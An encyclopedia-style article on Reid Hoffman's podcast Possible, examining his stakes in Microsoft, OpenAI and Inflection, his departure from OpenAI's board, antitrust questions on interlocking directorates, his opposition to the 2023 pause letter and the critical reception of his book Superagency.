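# The Possible podcast: conflicts of interest, criticism and its place in the AI risk debate

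## The podcast and its host's stakes in AI at the launch in 2023

*Possible* is an interview podcast about how technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), could improve the future. Its hosts are Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, and Aria Finger. They released a trailer on 14 March 2023 and the first full episode the next day. Hoffman (2023) built the series around the question "what if, in the future, everything breaks humanity's way?" Each week a guest from a different field discussed it. The first was the comedian Trevor Noah on entertainment, followed by the director of a national laboratory on fusion energy, an engineer on phasing out fossil fuels, a university founder on teaching and a former New York transport commissioner on cities without cars. The production company Wonder Media Network made the show, and the feed lists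 Hoffman as author and copyright holder.

Optimism is the premise of the programme, and the hosts were open about it. But the show later became a subject of dispute because Hoffman was involved in several of the companies whose products and prospects he was discussing.

### GPT-4 and Pi on the show

Every episode of the first season featured GPT-4 as a second guest. GPT-4 is a language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to write and answer in ordinary language) made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Before each recording, the producers had it write one or more short stories about a hopeful future in the human guest's field, and the guest responded to them. Kim Budil, the laboratory director, heard one about Karachi moving to fusion power. Noah reviewed a set of the model's light bulb jokes, then heard a story about a television programme tailored to each viewer.

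OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on the day the trailer came out. Hoffman recalled in Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023) that he had been using it since the previous summer. He had also written a book with it, *Impromptu*, which the episode notes later recommended. The first episodes of *Possible* therefore also gave listeners, few of whom had tried GPT-4, an early demonstration by someone with rare access to it.

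Pi, a chatbot from Inflection AI, a company Hoffman co-founded, followed in early May 2023. Inflection designed it as a supportive companion more than a source of facts. Possible's *Reflections on AI and season one* (2023), the season's closing episode, included a segment on "Reid's new company, Inflection" and linked to Pi in the notes. The hosts promised that each episode of the next season would include "Inflection's Pi, OpenAI's ChatGPT or other AI tools", according to Possible's *Reflections on AI and season two*. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Possible* lists, for instance, a segment of Pi's responses about restaurants fifty years from now in an episode with the chef Massimo Bottura.

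GPT-4 and Pi are the two names that recur in the show's descriptions, and the effect resembles product placement. The motive may not have been commercial, because Hoffman plainly admired these tools and a show about what AI can do has good reason to let people hear it. But he could have made the same point with a model in which he had no stake.

### What Hoffman held, and through whom

The largest company in which Hoffman had a role was Microsoft. It appointed him to its board on 14 March 2017, the year after it bought LinkedIn (Microsoft, 2017). He was still a director when the podcast launched, and did not announce that he would leave until June 2026. He held the seat personally, and it gave him a duty to Microsoft's shareholders. It also gave him a second tie to OpenAI, in which Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion. According to NECN, the reported terms gave Microsoft a share of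 OpenAI's profits until it had recouped the money.

Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation held the direct stake in OpenAI. OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and named "Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation" among the investors, without giving an amount (OpenAI, 2019). According to Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023), Hoffman later told an audience that he had been "first money in", through the foundation. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and everything above that cap went to the nonprofit. Because a charitable foundation's earnings go to its charitable purposes and not to its founder, the stake gave Hoffman a weaker financial motive than a personal shareholding would have, but he still had a reason to want OpenAI to do well.

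Hoffman also sat on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the profit-making arm. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, investors in a business that a nonprofit owns typically get no seat on the nonprofit's board, because it would look like a conflict of interest. OpenAI allowed such seats, but only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might diverge. OpenAI did not say in that announcement whether a stake held by a director's foundation counted as the director's own.

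Hoffman co-founded Inflection in early 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, who had led large-scale research projects there. Suleyman's announcement, which Greylock published, described Inflection as a consumer products company that would be developed within Greylock, Hoffman's venture capital firm, while Hoffman remained a full-time general partner there. Inflection closed a $225 million funding round that May. The Decoder (2022) reported that the investors were unknown, so its report does not show how much of the money was Hoffman's. When Pi came out a year later, Hoffman was on Inflection's board, and Suleyman said in an interview with Greylock that the company had built its own large language models and would offer them to other businesses. By then Inflection was selling, or about to sell, the same kind of product as OpenAI.

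Hoffman's other stakes came through Greylock, a venture firm. Greylock invests its clients' money in young companies and its partners take a share of the gains, so its funds owned the stakes and Hoffman stood to profit indirectly. The two relevant companies in March 2023 were Coda and Tome, which made software that generates slide presentations. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, reported that Hoffman had been on Tome's board since its first funding round in 2021. In August 2023, Hoffman gave up the general partner's role for Greylock's next fund, of $1 billion, but expected to stay on as an adviser and occasional investor, according to PYMNTS's *Reid Hoffman Reduces Role at Greylock Partners to Focus on AI*.

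These interests conflicted in business, where Inflection competed with OpenAI while Tome was an OpenAI customer. On the podcast they mostly aligned, since public enthusiasm for conversational AI benefited all of them. They were also connected to the podcast's content, production and distribution. Noah's work with Microsoft is a listed topic in the first episode, and Hoffman's credits for the fourth thank the media team at LinkedIn, a Microsoft subsidiary, for video production. Greylock put the first episode in its own podcast feed on the day of release. Greylock's *Introducing Possible* (2023) did identify Hoffman as the firm's general partner.

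### The departure from OpenAI's board

On Friday 3 March 2023, eleven days before the trailer, Hoffman announced in a LinkedIn post that he was leaving OpenAI's board. The reason he gave was that he and Greylock would be investing in companies "like Tome and Coda" that would use OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to its models and pay by volume (Gulf News, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*). He had begun to wonder whether his seat would "potentially look like it's leading to differential economic advancement".

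An OpenAI director who also invests in one of its customers could win that customer earlier access or better terms, and the customer's rivals will suspect him of it even if he never does. Hoffman said that OpenAI had been careful about conflicts until then, and that by leaving the board he could avoid later ones, both for OpenAI and for the Greylock companies he had backed. The parting looked friendly. Reuters reported that Hoffman called himself OpenAI's "ally", and Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied publicly that he looked forward to "much more collaboration". Hoffman stayed on Microsoft's board after leaving OpenAI's.

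Two months later Hoffman gave Fortune a different account, in which the conflict interfered with his work at Greylock at least as much as it threatened OpenAI. Startups kept asking him for special access to OpenAI's models, and as a director he had to refuse, which was awkward for an investor. When he discussed this with Altman, Altman told him he could keep helping the company from outside the board.

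A third account came out in November, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cited people familiar with the events, who said Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave. The conflict of interest in this account was Hoffman's role at Inflection. One of these people said Hoffman had played down that role, telling others that the company existed largely to help Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment, and Altman did not respond.

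Semafor's sources were anonymous and spoke in a week when everyone near OpenAI had reasons to assign blame, but the accounts fit together fairly well. In Hoffman's own retelling, Altman makes the case for Hoffman being off the board, and Hoffman could have recognised the conflict, disliked the remedy and still announced it gracefully. His public explanation gave little weight to Inflection. Meyer confirms that the resignation post referred to the company, so Hoffman did not conceal it, but he based his case on firms that bought from OpenAI rather than on the one that competed with it. A competitive conflict is harder to manage because other directors can decide the terms for a customer, but a director who has heard a rival's plans cannot forget them.

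Semafor's reporter thought that Hoffman should have stayed on OpenAI's board. He considered the risk small because Hoffman had little incentive to leak secrets or do harm. Inflection seemed a very different sort of company from OpenAI, Hoffman did not run it day to day, and its failure would not have hurt his fortune or reputation. The reporter saw a large benefit in having a director who had experienced most of what can happen to a startup, including quarrels among managers. After Hoffman left, the board shrank from nine members to six within months, and a majority of those six removed Altman. The reporter thought a director of Hoffman's stature might have prevented the removal. He concluded that, for a startup, a board with an apparent conflict can be better than an inexperienced one.

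This argument has some merit, and boards often act on it. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, described the usual practice to Meyer: the director discloses the conflict, the board lets him keep both roles, and he leaves the room and gives up his vote when the other company comes up. Chia also gave the standard objection, that the director still ends up knowing too much about both companies. Another weakness is that Semafor judges the board by whether it could keep a successful startup steady, but this board was responsible for a nonprofit's mission, which OpenAI had promised in 2019 to put ahead of investors' returns. The two sides were fighting that week over whether the mission needed a director who would have protected Altman. Hoffman had defended the board as he left it, in Newcomer's *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*, calling it diligent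 about its charitable duties and describing OpenAI as still fundamentally a nonprofit.

The argument for experience applies to the podcast better than the remedy of recusal does. Two months after Hoffman left the board, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came on *Possible* for an hour to discuss how they had built GPT-4 and how governments should regulate AI. Few other hosts could have arranged that interview or known as well what to ask. But a host cannot very well recuse himself from his own interview the way a director can from one agenda item.

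### Disclosure, selection and truth

A conflict of interest exists when someone's private stake could sway a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does, so having one is not in itself misconduct. By that definition, Hoffman had a conflict whenever he assessed AI for an audience in 2023. Critics and defenders of his public role have since argued over what that implies, often without separating three questions that require different evidence: whether listeners knew of the stake, whether it influenced the choice of guests and topics, and whether what Hoffman said was correct.

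The podcast's early record on disclosure is mixed. Hoffman's role in Inflection was explicit in the season's last episode, but the notes to Possible's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on AI and the future* (2023) introduce the guests by their titles and do not mention Hoffman's years on OpenAI's board or his foundation's investment in the company. The show's general description, which still named GPT-4 and Pi in June 2026, does not mention his links to the companies behind them. Hoffman may well have mentioned such ties in the recording, and they were not secret, since newspapers had covered his resignation from the board that spring. Still, a listener who knew only the written material for the Altman episode would have taken him for an interested outsider.

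The influence of Hoffman's holdings on the choice of guests and subjects is harder to establish. Most of the first guests came from outside the AI industry, which counts against the idea that he used the show to promote his holdings, though the choice of AI tools supports it. Any tilt towards good news could also come from the show's premise, which Hoffman seems to have believed well before the podcast began. He told Newcomer that he had agreed to help OpenAI at the start on condition that Elon Musk, a co-founder, stop saying "robocalypse", because the word evoked fear. Hoffman's optimism and his involvement in OpenAI go back to about the same time, so we can't simply assume that one caused the other. A comparison would help, for example with the guests of a similarly hopeful show whose host owned nothing in the field.

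In November 2023, while a Microsoft director, Hoffman objected to the idea that the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, should watch the AI industry for monopoly, and told Newcomer that "startups are not being impeded right now". His stake in AI is a good reason to check that claim against what was happening to startups, but it is not evidence that the claim was false. He could also be frank about the products' faults. In the Fortune interview he said that OpenAI's models could be wrong while appearing very confident, and that GPT-4 had put three nonexistent songs into a playlist for one of his readers.

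## Rival companies, the Microsoft board and the call for a pause, 2023 and 2024

When Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, he kept his seat on Microsoft's board and his role at Inflection, and the two companies began to compete that year. Microsoft was building its AI business around Copilot, a family of assistants that ran on OpenAI's GPT models, and Inflection's Pi competed with them. Hoffman was also a director of Tome, whose product competed with Microsoft's PowerPoint.

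In December 2023 Meyer, writing for Fortune, asked corporate governance specialists about these overlaps. He also asked about Marc Andreessen, a Meta director whose venture firm had backed OpenAI, Mistral AI and Character AI, and John Doerr, an Alphabet director who chaired a firm with a stake in a competitor to Google Cloud. Hoffman was the only one of the three who had co-founded the rival company. The specialists were commenting on the directors' board seats, and nobody in the article discussed *Possible*.

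### One seat or two

Nell Minow, vice chair of the advisory firm ValueEdge Advisors, thought each of these directors should decide which company came first and give up the other seat to someone independent. Charles Elson, who founded a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, agreed. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," he told Meyer, adding that the more the companies competed, the stronger the case for leaving.

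Minow did not think recusal, the usual remedy, could work here, because AI concerned "every aspect of operations and strategy". Recusal suits an occasional conflict, such as one over a contract with a single supplier. A Microsoft director who left the room whenever AI came up in 2023 would have missed much of the board's business.

David Berger, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, made the case for keeping such directors. He said companies often invite them because they know so much about the industry, and a board has to decide whether that knowledge is worth the risk and whether it trusts the person. He also pointed to California's strong policy against noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. In his view, Silicon Valley had grown partly because knowledge moved freely between its companies. The comparison is loose, because a director with two seats keeps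 attending meetings at both companies, unlike an employee who has left for a rival. Berger also warned that the custom could lead to monopolies and to a "bubble" of very rich people who lose touch with the world outside.

Microsoft, at least, knew what its director was doing, since it was one of the investors when Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, according to *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’* (Prakash, 2023). That fits Berger's picture of a board making an informed choice.

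Shareholders were in a weaker position. A listed US company sends them a proxy statement, and Securities and Exchange Commission rules require it to disclose significant transactions with a firm in which a director is involved. Meta's 2023 statement therefore mentioned Andreessen's interests in Coinbase, which bought advertising from Meta, and in Within, which Meta acquired. No rule requires a company to disclose a director's role in a competitor, and companies write proxy statements to satisfy the rules, as Berger explained. So a Microsoft shareholder might not learn from the proxy statement that a director had helped to found a rival.

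Elson expected directors who ignored competitive conflicts to get into trouble with shareholders eventually. Chia, the Rutgers specialist, doubted it, because shareholders very rarely vote a director out, and Berger said most shareholders were not thinking about the subject. Microsoft and Hoffman did not comment.

### What the law on interlocking directorates covers

Meyer wrote that these arrangements were legal because Section 8 of the Clayton Act applies only when both companies are publicly traded. Section 8 is the US antitrust provision against interlocking directorates, in which one person serves on the boards of two competing companies. It does not require the companies to be publicly traded. As quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), it bars anyone from serving "as a director or officer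 in any two corporations" that compete, with an exception for banks and trust companies.

The main limits on Section 8 concern company size. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) gives the figures then in use. The companies must have capital, surplus and undivided profits of more than $48,559,000. Even then, Section 8 does not apply if either company's competitive sales are below $4,855,900 or below 2% of its total sales, or if each company's competitive sales are below 4% of its total sales. A director whose two companies become competitors after the election has a year to resolve the conflict. The agencies also cited a December 2024 case in which the Chinese company Tencent, under scrutiny from the Justice Department, removed two directors from the board of Epic Games, an unlisted company.

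Where Section 8 applies, serving on both boards is unlawful in itself, without proof that competition suffered. Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for rivals to coordinate or swap secrets, so a director can't cure the breach by recusing themselves from discussions.

Meyer was therefore wrong that Inflection's private status put Hoffman outside the law, but his conclusion may well have been right because of the exemptions for small sales. Pi had come out only in May 2023, and Inflection may not have sold enough to reach the minimum. For Microsoft, 2% of sales was billions of dollars, probably more than its new assistants were earning.

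### Musk's claim over Microsoft and OpenAI

A Section 8 claim against Hoffman did reach a court, but it concerned his earlier service at Microsoft and OpenAI, not Inflection. Elon Musk sued in August 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of taking his donations for a charity and building a business. That November he added Hoffman and Microsoft as defendants and alleged, among 26 claims, that Hoffman had unlawfully sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023. The agencies' summary of the complaint dates the overlap from March 2017, and the court's summary dates it from March 2018. Either way, Hoffman was on both boards when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, putting in $1 billion in 2019.

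The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission took no position on the facts, but they did not want the court to hold that a resignation ends the matter. A director who has stepped down might do the same thing again elsewhere. A company might also still hold sensitive information it got through him, which could distort competition while the information stayed useful.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because Musk lacked standing to bring it. In the precedents that Musk and the agencies relied on, the director had resigned after legal action began or the authorities had brought the case. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board well over a year before Musk sued him, so Musk needed evidence that the overlap was likely to return. Musk's lawyers offered articles and interviews in which Hoffman suggested he had been unhappy about resigning. The judge accepted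 that Hoffman might have been dissatisfied, but found that this did not amount to a threat of a new interlock. She did not decide whether the old interlock had been lawful.

In April 2025 Hoffman asked the court to drop a claim under California's unfair competition law over the same board service, and Musk opposed the request, as MLex's *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'* (2025) reported. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 1 May, dealt only with the claims the court had chosen for an early trial, which did not include the board overlap. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) still named Hoffman and still listed a Section 8 count. A year later a jury rejected Musk's case against OpenAI and Altman, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI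 and Sam Altman*, but that case concerned OpenAI's move away from its original form. None of these decisions settled whether Hoffman had broken the law.

### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, as part of a deal with Inflection, and he went on to lead AI work at Microsoft. The Next Web's *Reid Hoffman leaves Microsoft’s board to go ‘founder mode’* (2026) described the deal as a $650 million "acqui-hire", a deal made mainly to get a startup's people.

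Inflection was a weaker competitor after its chief executive left for Microsoft, so the rivalry that troubled Minow and Elson mattered less. But the deal also gave Hoffman interests on both sides of a large transaction. As a Microsoft director he owed its shareholders the best available terms, and as a co-founder of Inflection he had reason to want a high price. Microsoft was on both sides too, having invested in Inflection the year before. The proxy rules do cover conflicts arising from significant transactions with a director's company.

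Chia had described this risk to Meyer three months earlier. He said that when a corporation buys a smaller rival tied to one of its directors, opponents of the deal look for ways to undo it and sue on the ground that the directors were serving themselves. The Next Web reported that the Inflection deal raised regulatory questions about conflicts on the boards of large technology companies. There was good reason to ask whether Hoffman acted improperly, because the deal was large and he was on both sides of it. The answer depends on facts that The Next Web's account does not give, above all whether he took any part in Microsoft's decision and how much of the $650 million went to Inflection's shareholders.

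### The case against a pause

Hoffman's companies also had a considerable stake in how fast AI developed. The pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Musk signed it, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and by September it had more than 33,000 signatures. Hoffman did not sign. In September, at the CogX Festival in London, he called the idea "foolish" and "anti-humanist", Prakash reported.

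He objected partly on practical grounds, mocking the notion that someone could issue a letter and "every human being" would stop. He would also have opposed a government order to halt, because he thought delay would hurt people who stood to gain from AI in fields like healthcare and education. When asked, he agreed that he was an "accelerationist", a word for those who want AI developed as fast as possible, usually with few restraints.

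He also argued that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer. If that is right, a pause would leave the public using worse systems for longer. This is his most important claim but also his least certain. A more capable model may follow instructions better and make fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage when it goes wrong or someone misuses it, which is what worried the people who signed the letter.

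Hoffman's favourite comparison was with cars. He told the London audience that manufacturers did not wait for seat belts and crumple zones before selling them, and that if society had insisted on waiting, everyone would have arrived by horse and carriage. He used the comparison again in December at a Fortune conference, where he said that "the real important thing is to not fumble the future", according to Sternlicht (2023), in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*.

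The comparison works well for faults that appear one at a time and that engineers can fix, such as chatbots' false statements, but it works badly for existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), because nobody could add the seat belt after the accident. It also exaggerates the letter's request by likening a six-month break in training the largest models, with existing ones still in use, to refusing to drive until every safety feature exists.

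Hoffman's position in 2023 was milder than the word "accelerationist" suggests. He accepted rules about testing and reporting, though not ones that would slow the work down. At the same conference he praised President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government, as a "very good start". He named election interference as a real danger and expected the online platforms to develop defences. Jim Steyer, who ran the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had less faith in the platforms and thought the public would have to shame them into acting.

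Hoffman's investments gave him conflicting interests in a pause, so they do not easily explain his view. A halt would have hurt OpenAI and Microsoft, which were ahead. Inflection was behind them, and a pause for the most powerful systems might have given it time to catch up. Still, Hoffman invested across the whole field, and such investors generally gain from fast progress. The signatories had interests too. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that the letter came out, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

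### The debate with Robert Wright

The author Robert Wright put the opposite view to Hoffman in person, in a conversation of nearly an hour and a half that Wright published on his own podcast in January 2024. The running order of *Techno-Optimism vs. Techno-Pessimism* (Wright, 2024) lists twelve minutes on whether anyone can slow AI down and whether they should, and almost as long on the kind of pessimism that irritated Hoffman most.

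A listener wrote in the discussion at Nonzero (2024) that Wright wanted to slow AI's development and that Hoffman dismissed this as a comment from "Bozoville". The report is second-hand and the listener agreed with Hoffman, so it is weak evidence of what either man argued, although "Bozoville" is consistent with "foolish". The summary by Bloggingheads.tv (2024) suggests a more balanced exchange about how anxiety about AI "goes wrong (and right)" and the pros and cons of a pause.

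Another listener wrote that AI was changing much faster than people's understanding of it, at a time when societies already could not agree on how to handle climate change or nuclear weapons. Hoffman's comparison with cars does not address this worry. On that view, a delay would give understanding time to catch up. It is unclear how much six months would have achieved, but in public Hoffman focused on the drawbacks of waiting and said little about what people might learn in the meantime.

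A third commenter tried Pi on "Reid's advice" and found it socially adept, but was worried that it tended to call him by someone else's name. Hoffman had apparently recommended Pi, a product of his own company, Inflection, during a debate about whether AI was moving too fast. Wright's notes did list the company among Hoffman's affiliations.

### What *Possible*'s listeners heard

*Possible* republished an episode of *Masters of Scale*, Hoffman's business podcast, in which he replied to the critics. Possible's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics* (2023) runs for 26 minutes and is dated 22 November, during the week of turmoil over Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. No critic took part. The interviewer was Jeff Berman, chief executive of the company that makes *Masters of Scale* and a longtime friend of Hoffman's.

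Hoffman's main example was medicine. Berman asked whether a parent who could not reach a doctor could show an AI system a picture of a child's rash and trust the answer. Hoffman replied in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics* that the technology could already do this, but providers were holding it back for fear of regulation and legal liability, which he called "absurdly stupid". He said critics, including journalists, were "causing thousands to millions of human beings to suffer" by dwelling on dangers and leaving out the benefits, while feeling virtuous about it. He added that he did not want people to stop criticising, only to "navigate intelligently" towards the benefits.

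The underlying point is serious, because billions of people have a smartphone but no doctor, and delay harms people whom nobody counts. But his account of the cause is not very convincing. He had just blamed medical regulation and liability, which existed long before anyone criticised chatbots, and he gave no example of criticism that had kept a medical assistant off the market. His evidence that GPT-4 could diagnose better than most general practitioners was a book by Peter Lee, a researcher at Microsoft.

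He was similarly relaxed about privacy. He thought people tended to exaggerate the risks of giving sensitive data to AI companies, and that curing a rash mattered more than knowing exactly what happened to the photograph of it. He acknowledged that a young company might make a mistake with the data, but thought users would still be better off overall.

In the episode, Berman also asked why Hoffman had not signed the pause letter, which Musk and Wozniak had signed. Hoffman instead answered about a statement that AI should be treated as an existential risk "along with climate change". He seems to have meant the short statement on extinction risk that many AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023. He agreed that AI "can be an existential risk" but called the statement naive because it left out the good that AI could do, such as preventing pandemics. Large benefits do not make a risk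 small, however, and someone could agree with everything he said about pandemics and still sign. Hoffman did not explain in the episode why he opposed a six-month pause.

Listeners also heard a lot about Microsoft. Besides Lee's book, Hoffman brought up Bing Chat, the share of Copilot's code suggestions that developers accepted, and an unreleased Microsoft program that had imitated his voice for an audiobook. Berman mentioned his "collaboration with Microsoft", and the notes to Possible's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics* promised a preview of the voice technology. Neither the notes nor the transcript mentions that Hoffman was a Microsoft director or had stakes in other AI companies. A month later he discussed much the same theme on another podcast. The notes to that episode, *The case for AI optimism* (2023), disclosed his seat on Microsoft's board, his past seat on OpenAI's and his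 role at Inflection in a couple of sentences.

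## The charge of industry advocacy and the split among AI optimists, 2025

In January 2025 Hoffman published *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*, written with the technology writer Greg Beato. It was the fullest statement of the outlook that *Possible*'s listeners had been hearing for two years. Hoffman and Beato use "agency" to mean a person's capacity to make choices and direct their own life. Superagency arises when millions of people gain a new power at once, so that each also benefits from the others having it. Hoffman's usual example is the car, which takes its owner further and also lets the doctor make house calls.

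One of the chapters on the dispute over risk in Hoffman and Beato's *Superagency* (2025) is titled "Innovation is Safety". They favour iterative deployment (releasing AI systems to the public in steps and correcting faults as they appear) over strict rules written in advance. Critics saw this as an AI investor making the industry's own case.

### How reviewers judged the book

Kirkus Reviews called the ideas in *Superagency* "industry-friendly" and found "little critical analysis" in the book. The reviewer's main example was a passage comparing rules for language models with laws against robbery, which reduce the chance of a mugging without ruling it out. The reviewer objected that these are very different fields with different risks. They are, but the passage makes a modest point that most supporters of regulation would accept. The reviewer's complaint about false dichotomies is stronger,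 because Hoffman and Beato say regulators cannot deliver certainty, which few regulators promise. Kirkus was judging the ideas and did not mention Hoffman's investments.

A review in People Matters, a human resources publication, criticized the authors for saying little about loneliness, screen addiction and the other harms of social media, or about how AI might concentrate wealth and power. The second omission is more awkward for Hoffman, who would be among those who benefit.

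Hoffman did face that question in public two days after publication, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* (2025). Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth unless political institutions prevent it. Hoffman replied that inequality was much older than industry, and that the head of Apple uses the same iPhone as an Uber driver. Equal access to a product is a benefit, but it doesn't affect who owns the company that sells it. Hoffman also suggested that auditors could check AI developers' conduct and report to the government on request.

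The information architect Jorge Arango's *Superagency* (2025) was much more favourable, praising the book as "refreshingly pragmatic" and siding with Hoffman's cautious optimists. He was persuaded largely by the historical argument that people had resisted the printing press, the steam engine and the telephone, often for good reasons, yet all three had left humanity better off. This record is good evidence about disruption that societies can recover from, but much weaker evidence about extinction, since no civilisation wiped out by a technology would be around to write the history.

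The endorsements came from both sides of the debate. The Apple Books page for Hoffman and Beato's book quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had signed the pause letter, calling the book "fascinating and insightful". The National CIO Review's *Superagency* reprints warm praise from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, where Hoffman was then a board member.

There are very few reviews of *Possible* itself. Podcast directories mostly reprint Hoffman's description of the show, and one, Podfriend, adds labels such as "Founder perspective" and "Optimistic tech". The critics who alleged industry advocacy in 2025 were therefore criticizing the book and its author. Their criticism applies to the podcast only because Hoffman made many of the same arguments there.

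### Hoffman's answer on his vested interest

Interviewers in 2025 generally disclosed Hoffman's stakes in AI. KQED's *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us* introduced him as "a longtime booster and investor in AI". At the Council on Foreign Relations, the moderator began with his seat on Microsoft's board and his early investment in OpenAI, and Hoffman added that he was a "cofounder of AI companies, and, and, and". These interviews disclosed more than the notes to the Altman episode of *Possible* had in 2023.

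Later in the event, someone asked Hoffman about electric air taxis. He said he was an investor in Joby, which makes them, and should probably not talk about the question at length. It would have been hard for him to follow the same rule for AI because the lecture was about AI.

The Observer, a British newspaper, asked him about his vested interest in AI. He replied that having an economic interest in a claim does not make it wrong, and that he invests according to beliefs he already holds.

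Whether a chatbot can diagnose a rash doesn't depend on who owns shares in it. But listeners also have to decide how far to trust claims they can't check, and the speaker's incentives are relevant to that decision. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had "line of sight" to a medical assistant that would be better than today's average general practitioner and run for under $5 an hour. A doctor with access to trial results could test that claim, but most listeners could only consider how reliable Hoffman was and what he stood to gain.

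The second part is plausible as biography, since his optimism about AI dates back at least to his involvement in OpenAI. It explains how he came to have the stake, but the stake still creates an incentive, because an investor who comes to doubt AI has more to lose by saying so than someone who never invested. The order of events also matters less each year, because even if a belief was sincere in 2015, its holder may be slow to revise it in 2025.

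Hoffman had faced a version of this charge before. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that when he described AI as an economic race with China, people often replied that he was speaking "as an industrialist" who wanted freedom to invest. He answered that he spoke "for society and our industry", and he thought DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just startled investors, had proved him right. DeepSeek did show that the competition was real. It did not settle whether the United States should respond with fewer restraints, and the interests of society and the industry may differ on that question.

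He also argued that people from the industry must help write the rules because "nobody else actually really understands it". He said that academics generally do not understand AI at scale, and that people who are frightened of it do not understand how to manage it. The argument has some merit, since only a few companies can train the largest models. But Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had become the best-known person warning of extinction, had spent a decade at Google.

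### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

Hoffman sorts opinion on AI into four camps and puts himself in the last. He used the labels throughout the book's publicity, including in a lecture covered by Knowledge at Wharton and in the Quartz interview *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, though his definitions shifted a little.

| Camp | In the book, as Arango summarises it | In Hoffman's talks and interviews |
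|---|---|---|
| Doomers | In the worst case, superintelligent AI with the wrong goals might destroy humanity | AI is an existential threat and people should stop it; in Quartz, also those who fear military misuse or mass job loss |
| Gloomers | Talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms such as job losses, disinformation and bias | AI is inevitable and the results will be bad |
| Zoomers | The gains will greatly exceed the risks | Full speed ahead |
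| Bloomers | AI can speed up human progress, but needs mindful development | Drive forward "while tapping the brakes", in Knowledge at Wharton's words |

Hoffman denied that "doomer" was name-calling, saying that doomers use the word themselves. Some do, often as a joke. The more serious problem is that his spoken definition combines the belief that AI might kill everyone with the desire to stop AI altogether. Someone can hold that belief and want only safety tests, a treaty or a six-month pause. The book's definition refers only to a worst case, so it would cover a great many people, arguably including Hoffman, who accepts that the danger is real.

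The gloomers sound resigned in Hoffman's talks, but Kirkus describes the gloomers in the book as people who favour official oversight, and people who have given up do not usually campaign for regulation. The bloomers are defined in a way almost anyone would accept, since nobody favours developing AI carelessly. People disagree about how much to slow development, and when.

Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a guide to the book, cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey suggesting that attitudes to AI vary along several independent scales. A person can be hopeful about AI in medicine and alarmed about its effect on jobs. This undermines the idea of four separate camps, though the categories can still give newcomers a rough guide.

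Hoffman was fairer to his opponents when asked to argue their side. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he explained that machines might become much smarter than people, and then either serve hostile humans or pursue their own goals with people in the way. He said it was good that people raised this argument, and also called such discussions "science fiction conversations".

### Whether AI lowers existential risk overall

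Hoffman's main reply to the doomers is that they look at one danger in isolation. In Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he called killer robots a "very remote possibility" but said a pandemic far worse than COVID-19 was an existential risk that only AI could counter, by detecting the disease and helping to create vaccines fast enough. By this reasoning, holding AI back to guard against killer robots would make the pandemic more dangerous.

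A note condensing one of Hoffman's video interviews, *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, gives a longer version that adds climate change, nuclear war and asteroids. He asks whether AI makes the total risk larger or smaller. He grants that it adds some chance of a superintelligent machine getting out of control and might make biological weapons easier to build, but he still thinks it improves humanity's chances a lot.

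Comparing totals is the right method, but the result depends on the numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that everything other than AI carries a 3% chance of existential catastrophe this century, and that AI would cut this to 2%. AI then lowers the total risk only if it adds less than one percentage point. Adding half a point would bring the total to 2.5%, while adding five would bring it to 7%. Even if AI eliminated every other risk, it would raise the total if it added more than three points.

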